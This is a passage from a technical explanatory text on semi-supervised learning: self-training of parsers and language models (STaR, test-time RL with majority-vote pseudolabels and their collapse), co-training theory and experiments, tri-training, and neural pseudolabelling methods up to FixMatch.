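This could simply be distillation. The teacher was the parser and reranker together, which scored 92.1 on the same section, so the retrained first stage still scored below its teacher. However, the combined system also improved when the old reranker was applied to trees from the new first stage. McClosky and colleagues got their best result by adding 1.75 million sentences and counting each hand-parsed sentence five times. On the standard test section, the full system improved from 91.3 to 92.1, so the student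 outperformed the teacher when combined with the same reranker.

It was unclear why self-training helped. The new parser was better mainly on sentences of 20 to 40 words and on those with several conjunctions. It was no better with unfamiliar words, which surprised McClosky and colleagues because the extra text contained many of them. They later tested four explanations in *When is Self-Training Effective for Parsing?* (McClosky, Charniak and Johnson, 2008).

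One was that self-training starts to work once the parser is accurate enough. The evidence went against this. A parser trained on only a tenth of the hand-parsed sentences scored 85.8, and rose to 87.7 by training on its own trees without a reranker. The parser trained on all of them scored 89.9 and gained nothing that way. (With the reranker's choices, the weaker parser rose further, to 88.4.)

Another possible explanation was that the old model would have scored the better trees higher, but its search had missed them. When McClosky and colleagues added the new parser's trees to the old system's lists, its score rose from 91.5 to 91.7, compared with 92.0 for self-training, so missed trees explain only part of the gain.

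They also tested which reranker features mattered. A reranker limited to features that the first stage roughly captures led to a score of 90.4, while one limited to the other features led to 91.1. McClosky and colleagues took this as evidence that the reranker helps by adding information the first stage lacks. This evidence is weak because the same limited reranker also chose the trees at test time, and a poorer reranker would lower the score even if the trees it chose for retraining had been just as useful.

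The most useful clue to why self-training helped was new combinations of familiar words. The hand-parsed text contained about 330,000 different pairs of neighbouring words, and the machine-parsed text added 4.8 million. Parses tended to improve for sentences with at least two of these new pairs and to get slightly worse for sentences with one or none. McClosky and colleagues then put parts of the new model into the old one. The part that predicts which words go together in a tree produced 0.3 points of the 1.0-point total gain, more than any other single part. They concluded that there was still no complete explanation.

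### Language models and the correctness check

A language model can write many answers to the same question, so a self-training program can select among answers as well as questions. In *STaR* (2022), GPT-J wrote out its reasoning before answering, and the program kept the reasoning only if the final answer was correct. The program fine-tuned the model on the reasoning it had kept, then repeated the process. When the model failed a question, the program could also give it the right answer as a hint and keep any reasoning that led to that answer.

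On a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-J trained with *STaR* scored 72.5%. A version of GPT-3 that was 30 times larger and trained to answer directly scored 73%. GPT-J scored lower when trained to answer directly, even though direct training used all the training questions and *STaR* could use only those for which it had acceptable reasoning.

This method needs the true answer to every training question, so only the reasoning is a pseudolabel. The check is also loose, because a random guess among five options passes about 20% of the time, whatever the reasoning before it.

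### Replacing the check with a vote

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained a model on the test questions themselves, without using the true answers. In their method, test-time reinforcement learning, the model writes 64 answers to each question, and the most common one becomes the pseudolabel. The program gives a reward of 1 to answers that match the pseudolabel and 0 to the rest, then adjusts the model to make rewarded answers more likely. It takes a new vote each time a question is repeated, so the pseudolabel can change. The method has no confidence threshold, so a pseudolabel from a badly split vote counts as much as one from a unanimous vote.

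The table shows the share of single answers that were right before and after training. AIME and MATH-500 are mathematics tests, and GPQA is a multiple-choice science test.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% → 24.0% | 55.8% → 83.2% | 33.2% → 37.7% |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
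| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% → 46.7% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

Training on one test also improved results on the others, so the models weren't only memorising the winning answers. More surprisingly, Zuo and colleagues found that a trained model could score higher than the original model's majority vote. This is possible because the votes improve as the model does.

The rewards can also be more accurate than the labels. Suppose 20% of the answers to a question are right, 30% share the same mistake, and the remaining 50% are scattered over other mistakes. The vote picks the shared mistake as the label, but the scattered answers still correctly get a reward of 0, so only half of the rewards are wrong.

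Some of the improvement may have little to do with the votes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, note that earlier studies found gains even from spurious rewards, and that others suggested that models might have seen test questions before. The method also needs answers that a program can compare. *Learning on the Job* (2025) left it out of its coding tests because two correct programs can look completely different.

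### When voting fails

Self-training can reinforce a wrong answer if that answer is the most common one. Suppose, in a toy model, that 30% of the samples for a question give the right answer, 40% give the same wrong answer, and each round of training doubles the odds of the most common answer. After three rounds, the wrong answer has 84% of the samples and the right one has 8%. After six, the right answer has about 1%, and nearly half the time it won't appear at all among 64 samples, so training can't reward it. If the right answer had started with 40%, six rounds would have raised it to 98%.

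*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this feedback loop and found that the share of questions where the majority answer is wrong rises sharply with difficulty. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the problem of bad pseudolabels gets worse during training, but most attempted fixes treat it as a fixed flaw.

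*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), the broadest study so far, compared majority voting with methods that reward a model for being confident. In theory, all of these methods strengthen the model's original preferences, which helps if the answers it favours are usually right. In the experiments, performance rose and then collapsed with every method. Careful tuning could delay the collapse but not prevent it, and when it happened depended mostly on the model's original preferences.

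This makes the stopping rule in step 6 far more important than it was for Yarowsky. Agreement among the model's answers doesn't show when to stop, because sharpening increases agreement whether the favoured answer is right or wrong. Without some true labels, it is hard to know when the decline has begun.

He and colleagues found that training on small sets of questions from one subject avoided the collapse, even when all the initial majority answers were wrong. That fits the good results of *TTRL*, which trained on short tests, and suggests that those results wouldn't carry over to long training on large collections. He and colleagues also found that the number of training steps a model lasts before collapsing predicts how much it would gain from reinforcement learning with true answers.

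Taking more samples makes a majority vote more likely to match the answer the model gives most often, but it doesn't correct that answer when it is wrong. Wang and colleagues bounded the chance of a mismatch. For a question with two possible answers, where each sampled answer is right with probability ρ, a vote among *m* samples differs from the model's more likely answer with probability at most exp(−2*m*(ρ − ½)²), which shrinks quickly as *m* grows. With ρ = 0.6, a vote among 15 samples is wrong about 21% of the time, and a vote among 65 about 5%. With ρ = 0.4, the same increase in samples raises the error rate from 79% to 95%.

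Wang and colleagues argue that a wrong majority generally can't be detected without outside information, so their method deals only with sampling error. It updates the model more cautiously on questions where the vote was split. Across six tests and five models, it matched or beat the strongest earlier method in 24 of 30 cases. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises voting for discarding the information in minority answers, some of which are right. According to *MS-TTRL* (2026), most newer methods still depend on how often the model gives each answer.

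The alternative is to add information from outside the model's preferences, as the reranker partly did for the parser. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* gives more weight to answers that pass a check with an external tool. On tasks where checking an answer is easier than finding one, He and colleagues saw steady improvement without a collapse, though they call the evidence preliminary. *Learning on the Job* selected training tasks relevant to the test from a larger collection. Training on these tasks beat majority voting on most tests for two Qwen3 models. For one of them, Qwen3-8B, training first on the selected tasks and then on the model's own votes gave the best results in mathematics.

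## Letting two learners label for each other: co-training

Self-training is poor at detecting its own mistakes because the classifier that evaluates a pseudolabel is much the same as the one that produced it. Co-training adds a second classifier that uses a different part of each example. Both start from the same few true labels, and each then labels examples for the other to learn from.

Blum and Mitchell (1998) introduced co-training in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* to classify university web pages. A program can classify a page by its own words or by the words in links to it. A link containing "my advisor", for instance, probably leads to a faculty member's home page. The program can label the pages behind such links as faculty pages and learn from their text that "research interests" is a common phrase on them. It can then find more pages with that phrase and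 learn new link words from the links to those pages.

### What two views rule out

Blum and Mitchell assume that each view is sufficient, meaning that one rule can label every page correctly from the page text alone and another can do so from the link text alone. They call a pair of rules compatible with the data if the two rules give the same label to every example that can occur. The program can look for incompatible pairs without true labels. If a link rule labels some page "course" and a text rule labels it "not course", at least one is wrong, and the program can discard the pair. How many pairs this eliminates depends on how loosely the views are connected. If every link repeated the whole text of its page, any text rule would always agree with the same rule applied to the link, and unlabelled pages could not eliminate any such pair.

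They also draw the data as a graph, with a dot for each page text on the left, a dot for each link text on the right, and a line for each example joining its two views. Two lines that meet at a dot must have the same label, because each view determines the label. All the examples in a connected part of the graph therefore share a label, so one true label is enough to label them all.

Suppose there are 1,000 page texts and 1,000 link texts, half of each belong to courses, and any course text can occur with any course link, as can any non-course text with any non-course link. A learner that only memorises page texts can label about 0.5% of new pages after five true labels. If the unlabelled examples have joined the graph into two parts, one per class, five random labels leave only a 3% chance that the learner can't label the next page. A random 10,000 of the 500,000 possible combinations would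 be enough to join the graph this way about nine times in ten.

Blum and Mitchell point out that Yarowsky's check on whole documents also fits the co-training setting, because it passes a label between examples that share one view, the document.

However, one course page with a misleading link could break this exact reasoning by joining the two halves of the graph, so that every page would have to share a label. Blum and Mitchell accept that real data will contain inconsistent examples, and the program they ran uses probabilities instead.

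### The program and its test on web pages

The task was to find course home pages, and the program ran as follows:

1. Draw a pool of 75 unlabelled pages at random.
2. Train one naive Bayes classifier on the page text and another on the link text, using all the pages labelled so far.
3. Let each classifier pick, from the pool, the one page it most confidently labels as a course page and the three it most confidently labels as something else.
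4. Add these pages to the shared labelled set, with the labels that the classifiers gave them.
5. Refill the pool with eight random pages and return to step 2. Stop after 30 rounds.

The one-to-three ratio matches the proportions in the collection, so it works like the quota in self-training. Earlier versions let the classifiers choose from all the unlabelled pages, but the small pool worked better. Blum and Mitchell guess that the pool forces the classifiers to choose more representative pages. With the whole collection available, a classifier can keep picking pages that closely resemble those it has already learned from.

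The collection held 1,051 pages from four American computer science departments, and 22% were course pages. Each run set aside 263 pages for testing and gave the program 12 true labels, 3 for course pages and 9 for others. That left 776 unlabelled pages, of which the program could label at most 240. The table shows the percentage of test pages misclassified, averaged over five random splits. The combined classifier multiplies the probabilities from the two views.

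| Training | Page text | Link text | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 true labels only | 12.9% | 12.4% | 11.1% |
| Co-training | 6.2% | 11.6% | 5.0% |

On 263 pages, the combined classifier's errors fell from about 29 to about 13. Always answering "not a course page" would give an error rate of 22%. The text classifier got down to an error rate of 6.2%, even though about half of its pseudolabels came from the link classifier, which still had an error rate of 11.6% at the end. Blum and Mitchell suspect that the links contain too few words to support an accurate rule. The link classifier could still supply useful labels because it only had to label the pages it was surest about.

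This is a big improvement on a small test that covers one task and reuses the same pages across its five splits. The experiment also has no self-trained classifier for comparison, so it can't show that the exchange between views caused the gain. Blum and Mitchell left the cause to further experiments.

### Why one learner's errors can be harmless to the other

Their main theorem gives conditions under which a poor rule is good enough to start from. It assumes that the views are independent given the class, so among course pages the link text carries no further information about the words on the page, and the same holds among the other pages. It also requires an algorithm for the text view that can learn from randomly mislabelled examples.

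The starting point is a "weakly useful" rule for links, such as "the link contains the word *handouts*". The rule must match more than a negligible share of pages, and the pages it matches must be noticeably more likely than average to be course pages.

Suppose half of 1,000 pages are course pages. A rule marks 30% of all the pages, and 70% of the pages it marks are course pages. It therefore marks 210 course pages and 90 others, which is 42% of the course pages and 18% of the rest. If we label every marked page positive and every unmarked page negative, the labels are wrong for 58% of the course pages and 18% of the rest.

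These errors are harmless because they are independent of the page's text. Every course page has the same 58% chance of a wrong label, whether it is full of the word "homework" or the word "syllabus", so a learner that sees only the page can't learn to reproduce the errors.

It may seem hopeless to learn from positives that are wrong more often than right. But Blum and Mitchell prove that learning is possible whenever the two noise rates add up to less than 1, and here they add up to 0.76. This is the same as requiring the rule to fire more often on course pages (42%) than on others (18%). In general the sum is

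1 − *c*(*q* − *p*) / (*p*(1 − *p*))

where *c* is how often the rule fires, *q* is how often it is right when it fires, and *p* is the share of positives. With the numbers above, that is 1 − 0.3 × 0.2 / 0.25 = 0.76. For any weakly useful rule, *q* is greater than *p*, so the sum is always below 1.

The next step in the proof is to make the two noise rates equal by changing a random 28.6% of the negative labels to positive, which leaves 41.4% of the labels in each class wrong. Existing algorithms can learn from this kind of uniform noise below one half, which Angluin and Laird analysed.

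The text learner can recover the class even though only 62% of the link rule's labels are right. Suppose 100 pages have practically the same text. The link rule will have marked about 42 of them if they are course pages and about 18 if they are not. A learner that sets the cut-off at 30 would misjudge about one course text in a hundred, and even fewer of the other texts.

Now suppose that half of the course pages are for lectures and half for laboratory courses, and that the link rule marks 84% of the lecture pages but none of the laboratory pages. It still marks 42% of all course pages, so the average noise rates haven't changed. But it now marks laboratory pages less often than non-course pages. The text learner will misclassify all the laboratory pages, and its accuracy will level off at 75% however many pages it gets.

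One reason to think independence plausible is that the person who writes a page is usually not the person who links to it. Blum and Mitchell nevertheless treat their own theorem as a reason for doubt, because independence would make learning easier than it is in most real problems. Under full independence, unlabelled data would rule out all but four pairs of rules: the correct pair, its exact opposite, "always yes" and "always no". For linear separators, an algorithm can in some cases learn the task from a single true label, which it needs only to choose between the correct rule and its opposite.

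### Natural and artificial splits

Nigam and Ghani (2000), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness and Applicability of Co-training*, compared methods that use a split of the features with methods that ignore it. The methods that used the split did better when it was natural and independent, and an artificial split could still help when the data had no natural one. Dividing a vocabulary in two can work if the text is redundant enough for each half to identify the topic, even though words from the same page are hardly independent.

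They also studied co-EM, which combines co-training with the expectation-maximization method of the earlier newsgroup experiments. The classifier for one view gives every unlabelled example a soft label. The classifier for the other view trains on those labels together with the true ones, then relabels the unlabelled examples for the first. Ordinary co-training adds a few hard labels each round and keeps them permanently. In co-EM a bad early label can change later, but the classifiers also train on the labels they are least sure of.

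Someone with plenty of true labels can test independence by checking whether the known course pages with "handouts" in their links contain the same mix of words as the other known course pages. Sufficiency is also easy to test, by training on each view separately. But neither test is reliable with only a dozen known course pages.

### Agreement as evidence of accuracy

Blum and Mitchell's theorem doesn't give an error rate computable from data. It also describes a single transfer from one view to the other, whereas their program ran for 30 rounds. Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester (2001), in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, saw "no apparent relationship" between the theorem and the program. Their own result bounds a classifier's error using the rate at which the two classifiers disagree on unlabelled examples, but it still assumes that the views are independent given the class.

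The argument is short if one ignores sampling error. Take the pages that the link classifier labels "course", and let *d* be the share of them that the text classifier labels differently. Dasgupta and colleagues show that at least 1 − 2*d* of these pages really are course pages. On those, by independence, the text classifier errs exactly as often as it does on course pages in general. Each such error is also a disagreement, so the error rate multiplied by (1 − 2*d*) can't exceed *d*:

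error on course pages ≤ *d* / (1 − 2*d*)

A disagreement rate of 5% therefore guarantees an error rate of at most 5.6%, and 10% guarantees at most 12.5%. At 25%, the bound rises to 50%, which is too loose to be useful. With a finite sample, the bound needs an extra margin, which grows with the complexity of the rules and shrinks as the unlabelled collection grows.

Two classifiers that always answer "not a course page" agree perfectly, but the guarantee doesn't cover them because its condition has to hold for each class separately. Two classifiers can also agree when both have the class names swapped, an error that a few true labels can reveal.

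The bound allows a classifier to abstain. If a classifier is always right but answers on very few examples, forcing it to guess on the rest would make its overall error rate close to that of random guessing. Because the bound counts only the examples the classifier answers, it can still show that those labels are nearly perfect. This is a formal reason for keeping only confident pseudolabels, as Yarowsky, and Blum and Mitchell, had done on intuition.

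Michael Collins and Yoram Singer had already made agreement a training objective in 1999, for a program that sorts names into types such as people and organisations. The two views were the name's spelling and its context. Their algorithm, CoBoost, builds a classifier for each view out of many simple weighted rules, alternating between the views. It chooses each new rule to lower a loss that penalises errors on labelled examples and disagreement with the other classifier's current labels on unlabelled ones. Unlike Blum and Mitchell's program, CoBoost uses every unlabelled example in every round.

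Collins and Singer gave no formal justification for this objective, but the bound provided one. Dasgupta and colleagues also proposed an algorithm that greedily grows two decision lists to lower the bound, but they left testing it to later work. Finding the pair of rules that agrees most is computationally hard in general (NP-hard even for linear separators), so practical programs have to use approximate searches like these.

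All of this depends on independence. In the laboratory-course example, the link rule never marks a laboratory page and the text learner has learned to reject them all, so the two agree on every laboratory page and are both wrong.

### From independence to expansion

Abney (2002), in *Bootstrapping*, argued that real data typically violate the independence assumption, and replaced it with a weaker one that still supports the agreement bound. Under this assumption, called weak dependence, one view may affect the other only up to a limit. If 10% of course pages mention laboratories, the share among course pages with "handouts" links can be lower than 10%, but not lower than some fixed fraction of it. The laboratory example breaks this rule because the share there is zero. Abney also wrote a greedy algorithm that maximises agreement, and it did about as well as Collins and Singer's on their name-sorting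 task.

Balcan, Blum and Yang (2004) argue in *Co-Training and Expansion* that weak dependence is still a much stronger assumption than it looks. Suppose the link learner recognises a small set of course pages, and the text learner trains on that set until it misses only 1% of it. If the fixed fraction is one tenth, a text learner that missed more than 10% of all course pages would also miss more than 1% of its training set. It misses only 1%, so it must already recognise at least 90% of all course pages, however small the set was. One round would then produce nearly all the improvement, which makes it hard to see why practical programs need 30.

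Balcan and colleagues proposed a condition that does explain the rounds. Consider only the positive examples. At any moment both learners recognise some of them, neither recognises some others, and exactly one learner recognises the rest. Progress can come only from examples that exactly one learner recognises, because there it has something to teach the other. The data are ε-expanding if, whatever sets the learners recognise,

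Pr(exactly one) ≥ ε × min[Pr(both), Pr(neither)]

One of their examples has clusters in each view. Suppose each cluster of course pages in one view occurs with only three in the other, rather than with all of them as it would under independence. A true label in one text cluster then spreads to three link clusters, then to perhaps six more text clusters, then to about twelve more link clusters, and so on. With 1,000 clusters in each view, reaching most of them takes around ten steps, and is possible only if the connections don't form closed groups. In another example, both views are the same list of *d* measurements, except that one measurement, chosen at random, is redrawn in the second view. These views are almost copies and fail weak dependence badly, but they still expand at a rate of about 1/*d*.

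Balcan and colleagues prove that, if the data expand, repeated co-training reaches any target error rate ε in a number of rounds roughly proportional to 1/ε. They also argue that something like expansion is necessary, though only for the sets the learners actually pass through, because without it the learners could get stuck with nothing left to teach each other. Wang and Zhou (2010), in *A New Analysis of Co-Training*, later treated the process as labels spreading through two graphs at once and gave a necessary and sufficient condition for it to succeed. Lang and colleagues have since generalized expansion to bound the error of a student trained on weak labels.

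The weaker assumption about the data requires a stronger one about the learners, which may abstain but must never be confident and wrong. This is possible for some simple rules. If the positive examples fill a rectangle, for instance, a learner can draw the smallest rectangle around the positives it has seen, and everything inside will be positive. Naive Bayes and neural networks have no such guarantee.

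Balcan and colleagues also analyzed, less rigorously, the case where a small share of examples have views that point to different classes. Correct labels spread first because they have a head start. Wrong labels cross into the other class and then spread at the same rate.

Their equations are easy to work through by hand for one case. Suppose the two classes are equally common, coverage roughly doubles each round while it is small, 1% of examples have conflicting views, and the learners start with 0.1% of the positives. After 12 rounds they recognise 98% of the positives and wrongly accept 17% of the negatives, so accuracy is about 91%. Two rounds later accuracy is down to 74%, because there were few positives left to add and the learners now accept 53% of the negatives.

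In simulations on random graphs, with 5,000 clusters per class and noise rates of 10%, 1% and 0.1%, accuracy showed the same rise and fall. It peaks roughly when the share of positives recognised and the share of negatives wrongly accepted add up to 100%. This point is hard to detect without true labels, so choosing the number of rounds is as hard here as it was for language models trained on their own votes.

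Pierce and Cardie (2001), in *Limitations of co-training for natural language learning from large datasets*, met this problem when they used co-training to find simple noun phrases, a task that normally takes a large amount of labelled text. Co-training closed 36% of the gap in error between the initial classifier and one trained on true labels for all the data, a performance gap recovered of 0.36. After that, the declining quality of the pseudolabels hindered further progress. They had a person correct the labels as the program produced them, which works but gives up part of the saving in labelling work.

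### Two or three learners with one view

Most datasets don't have two natural views. One alternative is to give different learners the same features and rely on them to make different mistakes. Sally Goldman and Yan Zhou did this in 2000 with two learning algorithms, each of which labelled examples for the other when statistical tests suggested its labels would be reliable.

Zhou and Li (2005), in *Tri-training*, removed the need for two views or two algorithms by training three classifiers of the same kind on different random resamples of the labelled set. In each round, if two of the classifiers agree on an example, they label it for the third. No classifier has to estimate its own confidence, which helps when those estimates are poor, as they are for naive Bayes.

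The value of the agreement depends on how different the classifiers are. If two classifiers are each right 80% of the time on a two-class problem and their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of examples and are right on 94% of those. If they make exactly the same errors, they agree on everything and are right on 80%, so the third classifier gets labels no more accurate than either one would give alone. Classifiers trained on resamples of a small labelled set fall somewhere between these extremes, and they become more alike as they train on each other's labels.

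Tri-training therefore limits how many labels a classifier may accept. Zhou and Li used Angluin and Laird's analysis of random noise to derive a test that each new batch must pass: it must be larger than the last one but contain fewer wrong labels in total. If the last batch had 1,000 labels with an estimated error rate of 10%, it had about 100 wrong ones. A batch of 1,500 at 6% passes, with 90 wrong. A batch of 2,000 at 6% would have 120, so the program keeps a random 1,666 of them. The test's weakness is that the program estimates the error rate on the original labelled examples, which the classifiers have already trained on.

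Another approach is to look for a good split of the features instead of making an arbitrary one. *Automatic Feature Decomposition for Single View Co-training* (Chen, Weinberger and Chen, 2011) presents an algorithm, guided by the expansion analysis, that splits the features during training in the way that should help co-training most.

When there is no natural split, though, a second learner may not be worth the trouble. Ng and Cardie (2003), in *Weakly Supervised Natural Language Learning Without Redundant Views*, compared co-training, self-training and EM on a language task without such a split. Self-training and a version of EM that also selects features both did better than co-training and were less sensitive to their settings. The lower sensitivity may matter as much as the accuracy, because Blum and Mitchell's program has many settings and there are usually few labels to tune them with.

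### Recent uses

In 2025 and 2026, two-learner labelling appears mostly in neural-network training, usually under other names. One use is medical image segmentation, where outlining an organ or a tumour takes a specialist's time. In cross pseudo supervision, a method from 2021, two networks with different random starting weights see the same image, and each trains on the other's label for every pixel. As in tri-training, there is only one view, so the method depends on the networks staying different.

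Something closer to two views is possible with language models. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) pairs each question with a reworded version and uses the majority answer to one version as the pseudolabel for the other. This makes it harder for a model to reward itself for an answer that depends on the exact wording. But the same model answers both versions, so if it makes a mathematical error and doesn't just misread the phrasing, it will probably give the same wrong answer to both and be rewarded for it.

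## Training neural networks on pseudolabels

Most of the programs described so far finish training a classifier before they label again. A neural network learns in thousands or millions of small steps, so it can relabel examples at every step and learn from the new labels immediately. The training loss then includes an additional term for the pseudolabels.

### Rewarding confident predictions

Ordinary training gives a neural network nothing to learn from an unlabelled example. All anyone knows is that the example belongs to one of the classes, and the network's probabilities for the classes add up to 1 whatever it predicts. In 2004, Grandvalet and Bengio, in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, got around this by assuming that the classes overlap very little, so that a good classifier should be sure of most of its answers. They measured how unsure it is by the entropy of its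 prediction:

*H* = −Σⱼ *p*ⱼ log *p*ⱼ

Here *p*ⱼ is the probability of class *j*. With two classes and natural logarithms, *H* is 0.69 for an even split, 0.33 if one class has probability 0.9, and 0.06 if one class has probability 0.99. Training minimizes the usual loss on labelled examples plus λ times the entropy on unlabelled ones.

This tends to move the boundary out of crowded regions, because the examples nearest the boundary have the highest entropy. A very flexible classifier can cheat by switching abruptly from one class to the other between two neighbouring examples, and so be confident about both. Grandvalet and Bengio therefore also penalized abrupt changes. They showed that setting λ to 1 gives a form of self-training, and suggested raising it slowly from a smaller value to avoid getting stuck in a poor solution. (Burns and colleagues later added a related confidence term when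 training large language models on small models' answers.)

On artificial data with two clusters in 50 dimensions, logistic regression had an average error rate over 75 set-ups of 14.9% when it ignored the unlabelled examples and 14.1% with the entropy term. With true labels for every example, the error rate was 10.4%, so the entropy term closed a little under a fifth of the gap. EM did worst, at 15.6%, even though it correctly assumed the kind of clusters that had produced the data. It had many more quantities to estimate, and overtook the entropy method only when there were 100 times as many unlabelled examples as labelled ones.

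In another test, the true boundary cut through the middle of both clusters. EM got steadily worse as the number of unlabelled examples increased. The entropy method did about as well as training on the labelled examples alone, because cross-validation set λ close to zero, which gave the unlabelled examples almost no influence.

### Pseudo-Label

Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, used an even simpler term. At every step, the network's most probable class for an unlabelled image becomes a hard label, and the network trains on it as if it were true:

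*L* = (mean loss on true labels) + α(*t*) × (mean loss on pseudolabels)

The weight α depends on the epoch *t*, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. In the basic version, α is 0 for the first 100 epochs, so the network first learns from true labels only. It then rises linearly to 3 at epoch 600 and stays there. Lee found this schedule very important because too high a weight disrupts learning even on the labelled images, while too low a weight keeps the network from benefiting from the unlabelled ones.

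Lee tested a network with a single hidden layer on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. With 600 true labels, the unlabelled images cut the error rate from 8.57% to 5.03%. With 3,000 labels, they cut it from 3.72% to 2.80%. Lee also used 1,000 other labelled images to choose the settings, which is more than the 600 labelled images used for training in the first case.

Lee describes the method as equivalent to entropy minimization. This is roughly right, since both reward confidence, but their gradients are largest at different levels of confidence. In a two-class problem where the network gives the favoured class probability 0.95, the derivative of the loss with respect to the log-odds has magnitude 0.14 for the entropy term and 0.05 for the hard pseudolabel. At probability 0.51, the magnitudes are 0.01 and 0.49. Hard pseudolabels therefore have their strongest effect when they are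 little better than random guesses.

The obvious remedy is to drop the doubtful labels. Lee kept them all, but later descriptions of the method, such as the one in *LabelBench* (2023), usually include a fixed confidence threshold. According to *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024), most semi-supervised pseudolabelling methods in the field improve on Lee's.

### Giving the same answer to an altered image

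A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after being shifted by a few pixels. Consistency training uses this fact by penalizing a network for giving different predictions for two altered copies of an unlabelled image. The penalty can't train a classifier alone, because a network that gives every image the same answer incurs no penalty, so consistency training always includes a loss on true labels as well.

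One copy supplies the target and the other the prediction, so the network is its own teacher. Tarvainen and Valpola (2017), in *Mean teachers are better role models*, improved the targets by making the teacher a running average of the student's past weights:

teacher's new weights = *a* × (teacher's old weights) + (1 − *a*) × (student's weights)

Mean Teacher sets *a*, the decay rate in its running average of the student's weights, to 0.99 early in training, when the student changes quickly and old weights are soon out of date. Later it raises *a* to 0.999, which averages over roughly the last thousand steps. An averaged network is usually more accurate than the latest one, and maintaining it takes very little computation. On photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset) with 250 true labels, training on the labels alone gave an error rate of 27.8%, consistency training without averaging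 gave 9.7%, and Mean Teacher gave 4.4%. With all 73,257 labels, Mean Teacher's error rate was about 2.5%.

Tarvainen and Valpola also warned of confirmation bias, in which a student grows more confident in wrong pseudolabels because it has trained on them. If the pseudolabels have too much weight in the loss, matching them reduces the loss more than predicting the true labels does, and the network stops learning anything new. Arazo and colleagues later studied the problem in detail.

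### FixMatch

Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, combined consistency training with thresholded pseudolabels. For each unlabelled image, the program does the following at every step:

1. Make a mildly altered copy, by shifting the image up to 12.5% and flipping it half the time. (It doesn't flip house numbers, since a mirrored digit may not be a digit.)
2. Run the network on this copy. If the most probable class has a probability of at least 0.95, make it a hard pseudolabel. Otherwise skip the image for now.
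3. Make a strongly altered copy, by applying random changes such as rotation, shearing and extreme contrast, and then blanking out a patch.
4. Train the network to predict the pseudolabel from the strongly altered copy.

Written as a formula, the unlabelled part of the loss for *n* images is

(1/*n*) Σ [max *q* ≥ 0.95] × (−log *p*(label))

where *q* is the prediction for the mild copy, *p* the prediction for the strong copy, and the square bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. The program adds this to the ordinary loss on labelled images.

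Suppose the network trains on one labelled image and seven unlabelled ones, the ratio that Sohn and colleagues used. It gives the labelled image's true class a probability of 0.90, so the labelled loss is −ln 0.90 = 0.105. One unlabelled image shows a cat. The network gives "cat" a probability of 0.97 on the mild copy, which passes the 0.95 threshold, but only 0.40 on the strong copy, so the loss for that image is −ln 0.40 = 0.916. Two more images pass, and their pseudolabels get 0.70 and 0.90 on the strong copies, for losses of 0.357 and 0.105. The other four fall below the threshold and add no loss. The unlabelled loss, averaged over all seven images, is (0.916 + 0.357 + 0.105) / 7 = 0.197, and adding the labelled loss gives a total of 0.302.

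If the program had trained on the mildly altered copy of the cat instead, the loss would have been −ln 0.97 = 0.030, about a thirtieth as much. This is an old problem in self-training, where the network learns least from the labels that are safest to use. FixMatch takes a safe label from a mildly altered copy and trains the network on a strongly altered one. It also divides the unlabelled loss by all seven images, including the four it skipped, so the loss is small early on, when few predictions pass the threshold, and grows as the network becomes confident. Sohn and colleagues found that this made a rising weight like Lee's unnecessary.

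The table shows error rates on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of tiny photographs in 10 and 100 classes. Sohn and colleagues reran the older methods with the same network and code, as Oliver and colleagues had urged in 2018. The "labels only" column is for a network trained only on strongly altered copies of the labelled images.

| Dataset | True labels | Labels only | Pseudo-Label | Mean Teacher | FixMatch |
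|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40 | 64.0% | – | – | 13.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 39.1% | 49.8% | 32.3% | 5.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 12.7% | 16.1% | 9.2% | 4.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 400 | 79.5% | – | – | 48.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,500 | 52.9% | 57.4% | 53.9% | 28.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 32.6% | 36.2% | 35.8% | 22.6% |

FixMatch has a very large advantage, but training on the labelled images alone (the "labels only" column) also beats Pseudo-Label in every row where both have a result, and beats Mean Teacher on CIFAR-100. Neither of those older methods used strong distortions. On CIFAR-100, then, good distortions of the labelled images helped more than using tens of thousands of unlabelled images in either of the older ways.

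The ablations, all on one set of 250 CIFAR-10 labels, also suggest that the distortions are important. When mildly distorted copies were used both to produce the pseudolabels and to train on them, accuracy peaked at 45% and then collapsed to 12%, barely above chance. When strongly distorted copies were used for both, training broke down early. The exact confidence threshold mattered much less. With a threshold of 0.95, the program kept 98% of pseudolabels by the end of training, 3.5% of them wrong, and test error was 4.84%. With 0.99, it kept 92%, 2.1% of them wrong, but test error was 5.05%. With 0.25, it kept every pseudolabel, and test error was 6.40%.

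Those distortions rely on a lot of human knowledge about photographs. Sohn and colleagues also tried two general-purpose replacements that need no such knowledge. With 250 labels, the error rate was 11.0% when they blended random pairs of images and 32.3% when they added tiny changes chosen to change the network's output, compared with 5.1% for FixMatch with the original distortions. Anyone applying the method to other data, such as sensor readings from a factory, would first have to work out which changes don't affect the correct label.

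Results with very few labels also depend heavily on which images happen to be labelled. With one randomly chosen labelled image per class on CIFAR-10, accuracy ranged from 49% to 85%. When Sohn and colleagues chose ten very typical images, accuracy was usually about 78%, and with ten outliers it was 10%, the same as guessing. They needed all the labels to identify the typical images, so this isn't a practical way to choose which images to label.

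### Thresholds that change during training

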